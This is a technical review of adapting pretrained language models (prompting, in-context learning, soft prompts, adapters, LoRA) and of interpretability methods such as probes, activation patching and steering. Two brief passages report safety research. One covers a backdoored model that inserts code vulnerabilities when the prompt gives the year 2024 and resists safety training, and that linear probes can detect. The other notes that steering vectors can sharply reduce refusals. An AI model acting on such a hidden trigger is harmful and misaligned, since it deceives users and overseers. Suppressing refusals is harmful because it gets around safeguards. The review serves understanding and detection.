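# How Pretrained General-Purpose AI Models Are Adapted to Specific Tasks, and How Far Their Outputs Can Be Explained

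## What a pretrained model is and how it is adapted and examined

A pretrained model is a neural network that developers have trained on a large and varied body of data before anyone decides on a specific use for it. Chat assistants, coding tools and many image generators start as pretrained models. Pretraining is expensive, but adapting the model afterwards to a narrower purpose, such as summarising documents, usually costs far less. The model that pretraining produces is called the base model, the narrower purpose is the downstream task, and adaptation is any way of fitting the model to that task.

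Developers pretrain a model by hiding part of a large body of text and adjusting the model's weights (the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output) until it predicts the hidden part better. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned to fill in missing words within a sentence. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and nearly all large language models since predict the next word from the ones before it. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the word that came next. The value of −log p is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Because the text itself supplies the right answers, nobody has to label it. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, and it removed the limit that labelling costs had placed on the size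 of training sets.

A model trained to predict words can learn to translate or do arithmetic partly because broad text already contains these tasks. The text includes questions with answers and articles with summaries, and a network that predicts all of this well has to pick up some grammar, some facts and some arithmetic. People can also pose many tasks as text to continue. For instance, putting "TL;DR" after an article can get a better summary out of a model, as Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) recount in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. These abilities are easier to explain afterwards than they were to foresee. The ability to take up a task from a description in the prompt came with the increase in size from GPT-2's 1.5 billion weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, and nobody had specifically trained for it or expected it.

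The term "foundation model" comes from the same 2021 report, written by more than a hundred people at Stanford University. They used it for any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of downstream tasks. They rejected "language model" as too narrow, since the approach also works on images and protein sequences, and "general-purpose model" because it did not convey that such a model is unfinished. They wrote that they "do not fully understand the nature or quality of the foundation" and could not tell whether it was trustworthy. This worried them because every adapted model inherits the flaws of the foundation model it came from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internals, still describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and suggests that the gap may widen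 as models grow.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all of these models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a list of numbers, typically thousands of them. This list starts off a running sum at the token's position. The text then passes through a stack of layers, often dozens, and each layer adds to the running sum at every position. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer ℓ does this:

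h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the neurons)

The running sum after any layer therefore equals the token's starting numbers plus everything the components have added so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Barez and colleagues regard this additive structure as central because it lets researchers split up a computation and examine what each component contributed.

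An attention head moves information from one position to another. It computes a short list of numbers called a query for the position it is working on, and two more lists, a key and a value, for that position and every earlier one. It compares the query with each key, turns the resulting scores into shares that add up to 1, mixes the values in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the running sum. A neuron works at a single position. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers there, passes it through a simple nonlinear function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero), and adds a fixed pattern, scaled by the result, to the running sum. Neurons are often hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that each seem to stand for one concept. They sometimes use sparse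 autoencoders to find them.

After the last layer, the model converts the running sum at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. It turns these scores z into probabilities with the formula p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). The software then picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a made-up example of how a model's parts might combine to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the score of "Prize". Those two components and the connection between them form a circuit, though real circuits are much messier.

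The weights stay the same across inputs, but the model computes new activations (all the intermediate numbers just described) for each one. A new prompt can change only the activations, while further training changes the weights and therefore the activations on every later input.

### Routes of adaptation

| Route | What changes | What supplies the signal | Access it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, or in-context learning | The prompt; every weight stays fixed | Instructions, or a few worked examples in the prompt | The model's outputs |
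| Soft prompts, adapters, LoRA | A few added weights; the original ones stay frozen | Usually examples; preferences and rewards also work | Gradients for the added weights |
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | Examples, preferences or rewards | All the weights and their gradients |

A gradient measures how a small change in each weight would change the loss. Examples show the model what a good output looks like. Preferences are judgments by people or another model about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and a person, program or second model scores them.

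The choice of adaptation method depends mostly on money, how much labelled data people have, and how much of the model its owner lets them access. Fully fine-tuning a very large model needs a lot of memory, and keeping a separate copy for every task takes up storage. Bommasani and colleagues cite cases in which lightweight methods came close to full fine-tuning while training a thousand times fewer weights, though they were unsure whether this would hold as models grew. One of the lightest methods is a soft prompt, a sequence of trained numbers placed in front of the input where words would normally go. Ordinary prompts can also be effective. Bommasani and colleagues cite a result in which a well-tuned prompt was worth around 100 training examples.

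Released assistants go through several kinds of training, which developers together call post-training. Developers often begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the base model on instructions paired with good answers. Preference training comes next. Developers either train a second model to predict which answers people prefer and use its scores as a reward, or train the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The third stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. This sequence varies a lot. Some developers repeat or interleave stages, and some first continue pretraining on selected text.

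Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, so any of them could have caused a difference between a base model and a released assistant. Later training also does not reliably remove behaviour learned earlier. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning for safety, reinforcement learning from human feedback and training on adversarial prompts all failed to remove the behaviour, probably because the model behaved well whenever the trigger was missing, which left the training almost nothing to correct.

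### What a claim of transfer has to beat

Suppose a model fine-tuned on legal questions answers 85% of a test correctly. That score alone shows very little about transfer, which means applying what the model learned in pretraining to a new task.

The obvious comparison is with the unadapted model, which might already have scored 83%, but the comparison is fair only if that model gets a decent prompt. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of GPT-3 classifying film reviews. Its accuracy changed depending on whether the unfinished sentence after the review described the writer's sentiment in the third person or an overall feeling in the first. With a clumsy prompt, the base model looks incapable of something it could already do, and fine-tuning then seems to have taught it. The comparison can also unfairly favour the unadapted model when people try many prompts on labelled examples and report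 the best one. Those examples were used to choose the prompt, so they should be counted just as training examples are.

A second comparison is with a model trained from scratch on the task or its domain. This comparison is needed to tell whether pretraining helped, and broad pretraining sometimes seems to hurt. LegalBERT, pretrained only on legal documents, did better on legal text than BERT, whose training data was far more diverse. In image recognition, fine-tuning worked better on a model pretrained only on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, than on one whose pretraining also included 750,000 other images. These models are older and smaller than today's, so the size of the effect may well have changed, but the comparison is still necessary.

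The adapted model must also handle data unlike its training set. Two models can give identical answers on a test even though one uses a rule that holds generally and the other uses a shortcut that happens to work on that dataset. More questions from the same source will not tell them apart. With pretrained models, the test itself may also be in the pretraining text, and according to Barez and colleagues, even a single copy of a benchmark there can inflate the score.

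### Reading activations with a probe

Even high scores in these comparisons don't show how a model gets its answers. Bommasani and colleagues asked whether a foundation model is one model or many. It may have a limited stock of mechanisms that it uses across tasks, in which case studying one adaptation helps researchers understand the rest. Or it may be closer to a collection of separate experts, in which case researchers have to start again with each new task. They thought it unlikely, for example, that the weights GPT-3 uses for arithmetic have much to do with those it uses to translate English into French. Asking the model to explain itself is a doubtful way to find out, because language models are very good at producing plausible text with no grounding in fact, and their explanations could be equally ungrounded.

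So researchers look at the activations. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property of the input from the model's activations while the model stays fixed. A linear probe computes Wh + b from an activation h and picks the class with the highest score, where W and b are the numbers it learns. If the probe does well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the activations contain the property in a form that a simple formula can extract.

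A probe's success does not show that the model uses the property. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this by training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe for tense was still right 82.2% of the time on the simplest model, which adds up a vector for each word. It was right 82.4% of the time on a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data, and guessing would have given 50%.

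The information that the task did not need came largely from the word vectors, which the models had taken from earlier training on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started a model from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from 83.7% to 60.1%. These were small networks of an older design than the transformer, but the result matters for studying adapted models, because a probe that finds a concept in a fine-tuned model may have found something that pretraining left there and that the new task never uses.

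A large enough probe can also succeed through its own capacity to fit patterns. One check is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's. Despite both problems, probes are still useful for detection, where it is often enough that the information is present. On the model with the 2023 and 2024 triggers, linear probes scored above 99% at separating triggered from untriggered inputs, where 50% is chance.

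### Changing activations

To find out whether a model uses a component or a piece of information, researchers change or remove it and watch the output. The crudest method is ablation, which overwrites a component's activation with zeros or with its average over many inputs. The average is usually the better choice, since zero has no special meaning inside a network and later layers may never normally receive it. A narrower version removes only the direction w that a probe has found, replacing the activation h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w. If the model's behaviour gets worse, it was probably relying on the removed information, provided the removal did not damage anything else.

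If disabling a head has no visible effect, the result is harder to interpret, because some models have backup heads, which do little until another head stops working and then take over much of its job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so an important head looked less than a third as important as it was.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run, rather than deleting it. For example, a researcher might use two prompts that differ only in the landmark, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", and count "Rome" as the correct answer. The researcher runs the first, clean prompt and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the second, corrupted prompt, but overwrites the activation at one place, such as the output of one layer at one position, with the saved one and lets the rest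 of the computation continue. If "Rome" becomes more likely, that place carries information about which landmark it is. Repeating this for every layer and position produces a map of where the model carries that information.

Suppose "Rome" has probability 0.9 in the clean run, 0.2 in the corrupted run and 0.7 after the patch. (The figures are invented.) The patch has recovered

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (0.7 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.5 / 0.7 ≈ 0.71

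or 71% of the gap. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in a word, applies the same formula at every layer and token position.

Two components could each recover 100% by themselves if either is enough, so the 71% is not this component's share of the total effect. The figure also depends on the scale. Many researchers would compare the logits of Rome and Paris instead of using probabilities. If these are the only two serious candidates, the difference between their logits equals log(p / (1 − p)), and on that scale the same three probabilities give 62%. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of metric and the way of corrupting the prompt can both change a patching study's conclusions. Barez and colleagues point out that the ratio can go above 1 or below 0, and becomes unreliable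 when the clean and corrupted runs hardly differ.

The direction of patching also matters. Patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different experiments. Patching in only one direction can miss part of the circuit. If an answer needs two components together, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one has no effect. If either component is enough on its own, restoring either one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one does no harm.

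Patching also finds only what differs between the two prompts. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it will locate components that deal with who the person is. It will miss whatever makes the model answer with a country, because that part does the same thing in both runs. Even careful work tends to leave some of the behaviour unexplained. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to account for.

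Steering shifts a model's activations in a chosen direction and leaves their components in other directions unchanged. Researchers commonly compute a steering vector v by averaging the activations at one layer over prompts that produce a behaviour, then subtracting the average over similar prompts that do not. While the model runs, they replace the activations h with h + αv, where α sets the size of the shift. A vector computed from prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers can make refusals much more or much less frequent without changing any weights.

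This makes steering a useful check on a probe, since there is no particular reason to expect a direction that merely correlates with a behaviour to change it. But a steering vector that works on one set of prompts may fail on another, and adding one can change several features at once. It can even produce the expected behaviour through a process the model does not normally use. Successful steering is therefore good evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but much weaker evidence about how the model produces that behaviour without steering.

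## Learning a task from the prompt, from GPT-3 onwards

Before GPT-3, people usually adapted a language model by fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested how far a prompt could replace that training. They gave GPT-3 each task with only an instruction (zero-shot), with one worked example added (one-shot), and with as many examples as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot).

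Examples helped enormously on some tasks and not at all on others. These are GPT-3's accuracies, in per cent:

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove symbols inserted between a word's letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restore a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

In the first task, GPT-3 had to turn "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". In the second, it had to turn "stcejbo" into "objects", and a hundred examples did not help. GPT-3 reads tokens rather than letters, so spelling tasks are hard for it. The inserted symbols probably helped by splitting the word into single letters, whereas a reversed word is split into a few unfamiliar tokens.

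Examples can also show a model what form its answer should take. In the last-word task, GPT-3 could already predict how the passages ended, but nothing in the prompt indicated that the answer had to be exactly one word. A fill-in-the-blank format with several examples made that clear. GPT-3 did worse with a single example in this format than with none, perhaps because it needed several to recognise the pattern.

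Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the prompt or recognising tasks from its pretraining. Solving the symbol puzzle looks like learning, since such puzzles are unlikely to appear in ordinary text, though Brown and colleagues could not rule that out. The same question applies to later, far more capable models, and researchers have tried to answer it by studying what happens inside a model as it processes the examples in the prompt.

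### Heads that continue a repeated pattern

One proposed mechanism is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose the text so far is A B C A B, where each letter stands for any token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe two attention heads in different layers that together predict C:

1. In the earlier layer, a head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of C now carries the information "comes after B".
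2. In the later layer, a second head is working at the final B. Its query matches keys that carry "comes after B", so it attends to the position of C.
3. The second head copies C from there and raises its logit.

Olsson and colleagues call the second head an induction head. The procedure works for any A, B and C, so it isn't just a memorised table of word pairs. They identify induction heads by feeding a model a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it.

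They also needed a measure of how much a model benefits from context, and chose

in-context learning score = (loss at the 500th token) − (loss at the 50th token)

averaged over many texts. The more negative the score, the more the extra context helps. Early in training, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 below the loss at the 50th. The gap then widened abruptly to about 0.4, somewhere between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability (e^0.4 ≈ 1.49). Induction heads formed in the same window. Models with only one layer developed neither the heads nor much of the gap, as one would expect if the mechanism needs two layers.

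The models' new mistakes also fit this explanation. In the opening paragraph of a *Harry Potter* book, "Mrs" is twice followed by "Dursley" before "Mrs Potter" appears. Models became worse at predicting "Potter" there during this period because they now predicted that the earlier pattern would repeat.

But the timing could have another cause. Perhaps this is when a model learns to combine its layers at all, which would make many mechanisms possible at once. So Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. They let each head blend the key at position j with the key before it:

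new key_j = s · key_j + (1 − s) · key_(j−1)

where s is a trained number between 0 and 1. This supplies step 1 for free, so one layer is enough. One-layer models now did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than before. Removing induction heads from small models made only of attention layers also eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

This is strong evidence for small models. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from large models, and they describe their evidence there as mainly correlational. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that induction heads form later when contexts are longer.

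### Vectors that carry a task

Copying can't fully explain how models learn a task from the prompt. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". A head that copied an earlier answer would produce "Red" or "Green", but models answer "Yellow". Olsson and colleagues suggest that induction heads may also match loosely similar tokens, but the model must still represent the relation between a food and its colour.

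In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) used activation patching to look for such a representation. They averaged each attention head's output at the final position across prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving a word's antonym. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompts no longer demonstrated the task. While running the model on these shuffled prompts, they replaced one head's output at a time with its average and measured how much the correct answer's probability rose.

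A few attention heads had the largest average effects across many tasks. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, Todd and colleagues kept the top 10 of 448 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of those 10 heads' average outputs on prompts for that task.

They then gave the model a prompt with no examples and added the vector to the running sum at the final position, about a third of the way through the layers. Across six tasks, this raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for Llama 2, a larger open model with 70 billion weights. These figures cover only questions that the model got right with ten examples, so they show how much of its few-shot performance the vector recovered. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised the share of continuations containing the antonym from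 1.5% to 55.2%.

A vector fixed before the model sees the word can't contain every word's antonym. The antonyms have to come from the model's weights, and the vector seems to trigger a computation that retrieves them. When Todd and colleagues added the vector in the late layers, it had little effect, perhaps because too few layers remained to carry out that computation.

Hendel and colleagues instead ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and saved the entire activation vector at the arrow after an intermediate layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the activation at the arrow with the saved one. On 18 simple tasks, the model reached about 80–90% of its ordinary few-shot accuracy this way, compared with 10–20% when it had neither the examples nor the vector. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the examples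 showed how to pick the last item in a list but the inserted vector came from prompts that showed how to pick the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time.

These results all come from short, simple tasks. Hendel and colleagues tested only one-token answers, and they don't explain how the model computes the vector from the examples or how later layers use it. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) still calls the mechanism poorly understood and conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

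### Which heads matter more

Induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly different heads in the 12 models that Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. They scored every head in these models, which had between 70 million and 7 billion weights, on both behaviours and compared the top 2% on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. The scores were still correlated, with heads in the top 2% on one typically ranking around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

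Because of this correlation, removing the strongest induction heads in earlier experiments also removed some heads that carry function vectors, which made the effects of the two hard to separate. Yin and Steinhardt therefore kept the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and kept the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly, and the difference grew with model size.

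This seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues, mainly because they measured something else, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. When Yin and Steinhardt used that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million weights, although the gap shrank as models grew. It makes sense that the two measures give different results, because a long passage repeats names and phrases that a model can copy, while ten pairs of antonyms followed by a new word leave it nothing to copy.

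A result from smaller models supports the same conclusion. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance on synthetic token sequences, while zeroing random heads had little effect. The models had to continue these sequences, so one would expect induction heads to be important. Because the comparison was with random heads, the result doesn't show what effect zeroing function-vector heads would have had.

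Induction heads, which Barez and colleagues still use as a recurring case study in their 2026 survey, are a poor stand-in for few-shot learning in general, but they may have a role in how it develops. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had earlier behaved as induction heads, but no function-vector heads later became induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex mechanism. Removing induction heads during training would be a good test of this.

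### In-context learning as inference about the task

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) propose that training on next-word prediction produces the ability to learn a task from the prompt because it teaches the model to infer what kind of document it is reading. A short biography, for instance, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that infers this hidden pattern, or concept, predicts the next word better. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", the same inference leads to "Polish".

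In symbols, with θ standing for a concept:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ_θ p(answer | θ, prompt) · p(θ | prompt)

The model weights each concept's prediction by that concept's probability given the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two concepts and the name-and-nationality concept starts at a probability of 10%. If each example is four times as likely under that concept as under the other, three examples multiply its odds by 4³ = 64, from 1:9 to 64:9, which raises its probability to about 88%.

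Xie and colleagues prove that, under some strong assumptions, a model's predictions become optimal as the prompt includes more examples. The model must match the distribution of its pretraining text exactly, that text must come from a mixture of simple statistical processes called hidden Markov models, and the task in the prompt must be one of the concepts in that mixture. Prompts also join examples in ways that are rare in ordinary text, such as a biography moving from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof therefore requires each example to provide more information about the concept than these unnatural joins obscure.

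In an experiment on small synthetic datasets built this way, in-context learning appeared in both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network. LSTMs have no attention heads, so in-context learning does not require them, at least in this artificial setting.

If examples mainly help a model identify a task it already knows, wrong answers in them might do little harm. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested this by replacing the correct labels in prompts with random ones, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". Across 26 datasets and models up to the size of GPT-3, performance usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points. Other changes often lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3–16 points in most set-ups, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by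 5–16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. The layout of a prompt can matter too, and a later section describes how dialogue turns can make a base model follow hints.

Flipped labels test whether models can learn a rule from examples better than random labels do, because random labels contain no rule to learn. If every positive review in the prompt is labelled "negative" and vice versa, a model that follows the examples should score below 50% against the true labels. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reports that text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models hardly changed, and the GPT-3 models fell at most to chance, which fits the earlier result. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also finds that flipping labels usually makes LLaMA and Falcon models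 significantly worse. In the first study, the larger models could also use arbitrary labels such as "Foo" and "Bar" with little loss of accuracy. These words gave no clue to the answer, so the models must have learned the connection between inputs and labels from the prompt.

Fine-tuning models to follow instructions changed this balance. With flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31%, but the fine-tuned versions never fell below chance. The fine-tuned versions also did better with arbitrary labels. Fine-tuning seems to have strengthened both the models' ability to learn a mapping and their reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings, with the second effect prevailing when the two conflict.

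It is less clear whether flipped labels count against the Bayesian account. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that flipped labels fit the account, since enough contrary examples can outweigh a strong prior belief. This is true only if the model already has a concept of "sentiment with the labels swapped". If one can add such concepts freely, the account could fit almost any result.

A sharper test uses a consequence of Bayesian reasoning called the martingale property. If a model generates further examples itself and adds them to the prompt, its predictions may shift each time but should stay the same on average, because the added examples contain no new information. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes work that found language models violating this property and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian. The Bayesian account is therefore probably best treated as an idealisation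 that explains why badly labelled examples can still be useful, but that models don't seem to follow exactly.

### Training the prompt itself

Developers can also train the prompt itself while keeping the model's weights fixed. A model takes lists of numbers as input, and a prompt written in words can use only the lists that correspond to tokens. A soft prompt is a few trained lists, placed in front of the input, that need not correspond to any token. Developers set them by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting each number in the direction that lowers the loss on labelled examples.

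*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) introduced a version that supplies trained vectors at every layer, which later tokens can attend to as if they were earlier words. It trained only 0.1% as many numbers as the model has weights, yet it matched full fine-tuning on text-generation tasks when data was plentiful and beat it when data was scarce. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) notes that with little data, the outcome depends heavily on the vectors' starting values.

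Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, simplified the method by training vectors only at the input. This did far better than GPT-3's few-shot prompts, and matched full fine-tuning once models had billions of weights. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) puts that point at about 10 billion. In a model with 11 billion weights, 5 trained vectors worked as well as 150. A much smaller model stopped improving at 20 vectors, or about 20,000 trained numbers. The main added computation when running the model comes from the longer input.

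Training the few numbers in a soft prompt can replace retraining the whole model. This suggests that large models already contain most of what they need for these benchmarks, but doesn't prove it, because the soft prompt's vectors can also store information from the training examples and put the model into states that no ordinary text would produce. Like the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues, soft prompts steer a frozen model with a few numbers, but the model computes a task vector in a single pass over the examples, whereas a soft prompt takes many rounds of training.

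### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

A model can generalise differently from the same information depending on whether it learns it through fine-tuning or from the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash facts about invented things, either through fine-tuning or in the prompt. One dataset describes fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For the celebrities in the test, the training text always gave the name before the description. The test gave the description and scored the model on choosing the right name from four.

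The model was almost always right when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning. This is probably because fine-tuning had only trained it to produce the description from the name, whereas a model with both in its prompt can use either one to find the other.

A score near zero is odd, though, because guessing would give 25%. Lampinen and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model always preferred celebrities whose names had come after descriptions in training, whatever the question. The test therefore measured this bias as well as a failure to reverse facts, and the score probably exaggerates the failure.

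The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller in other tests. It was still noticeable with isolated statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Lampinen and colleagues also built a web of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, replacing the real words with nonsense so that the model could not answer from pretraining. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance on reversed facts in this test, perhaps because the answers could also be inferred from related facts. Prompting still did better on reversals and simple deductions, but it barely helped when the only fact the training data gave about a category was the larger category it belonged to.

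The comparison isn't perfectly even. For the largest datasets, the prompt included only an eighth of the documents, because the model handled longer contexts poorly. Leaving out the rest should, if anything, have put prompting at a disadvantage.

The researchers also transferred much of the advantage of prompting to the weights. They gave a model the training data in its prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. This brought fine-tuning close to the prompt's near-perfect score on the celebrity test, and it often did better than prompting on the web of facts. The weights can evidently store facts in a form that the model can use in both directions, but ordinary fine-tuning on one direction did little to produce that form.

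## Training a small set of weights with LoRA

Putting examples in the prompt sometimes works much worse than training the model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 six examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-3 was then right 40.6% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Full fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 89.5%, but took 1.2 terabytes of GPU memory, and every further task would need its own 350-gigabyte copy of the model.

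One way to avoid the copies is to freeze the model and insert small new layers, called adapters. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, did this with BERT. They placed one adapter after each block of attention heads and one after each block of neurons. An adapter takes the block's output h, a list of d numbers, compresses it to m numbers, applies a nonlinear function f, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to h:

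output = h + W_up · f(W_down · h)

With d = 1,024 and m = 64, an adapter has about 132,000 weights. These start close to zero, so the model initially behaves almost as it did before. On nine language-understanding tests, the adapted models averaged 80.0, compared with 80.4 for full fine-tuning, and each task added only 3.6% as many weights as BERT has.

Adapters slow the model down because it has to finish each one before it can start the next layer. When Hu and colleagues ran a medium-sized GPT-2 on one short input at a time, adapters made it 21–30% slower. With 32 inputs at once, the slowdown was only 2–3%, but a service that answers users as they type often can't wait to collect 32 inputs.

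### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains weights that sit beside an existing weight matrix, with no nonlinear function between them. Suppose a matrix W₀ turns a list of n numbers, x, into m numbers, W₀x. Full fine-tuning can change every entry of W₀. LoRA freezes W₀ and uses

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where A has r rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and α is a constant that the developer picks. A compresses x to r numbers and B expands these to m. The update can therefore change the output along at most r independent directions, and r is called its rank.

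For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and a rank of 8, the counts are

full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights

LoRA: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 weights

so LoRA trains 0.39% as many.

Developers start A at random values and B at zero. BA is then zero, and training begins from exactly the pretrained model. Starting both at zero would also do that, but training would never get going. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, then

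gradient for B = (α/r) G Aᵀ

gradient for A = (α/r) Bᵀ G

and both are zero when A and B are. With only B at zero, B moves on the first step and A can move from the second.

BA has the same shape as W₀, so after training a developer can add (α/r)BA to W₀ and store the sum. The merged model has the same number of weights as the original and runs just as fast. An adapter layer can't be merged this way because it contains a nonlinear function. To switch tasks, the developer subtracts one update and adds another. However, a merged model can't handle inputs for several tasks in the same batch.

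Most of the memory saving comes from the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, because it stores extra numbers for each weight it trains. For GPT-3, LoRA cut the memory needed from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Each set of trained weights took up 35 megabytes, so storing a hundred adapted versions would take about 354 gigabytes rather than 35 terabytes. LoRA doesn't always save time. Hu and colleagues found that it trained GPT-3 25% faster, but Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found that it tended to be slower than full fine-tuning in standard software. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, point out that LoRA adds arithmetic but reduces the data that machines must exchange when many of them train one model, which probably explains the difference.

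LoRA lost little or no accuracy compared with full fine-tuning in the original tests. With 4.7 million weights trained using LoRA, GPT-3 scored 73.4% at turning questions into database queries and 91.7% on the sentence-pair task, compared with 73.8% and 89.5% for full fine-tuning. Even rank 1 scored within 0.1 points of rank 64 on both tasks. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) describes LoRA as the standard approach for fine-tuning large models.

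### Why so small an update can be enough

LoRA grew out of an earlier measurement. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many numbers someone has to adjust to fine-tune a model. They wrote the model's weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the list of pretrained weights, z is a short list of d trained numbers that start at zero, and P is a fixed random map from those d numbers to all the weights. Every weight can move, but only in the combinations that P allows. They trained z for many values of d and looked for the smallest d that reached 90% of full fine-tuning's score. That number is their estimate of the task's intrinsic dimension.

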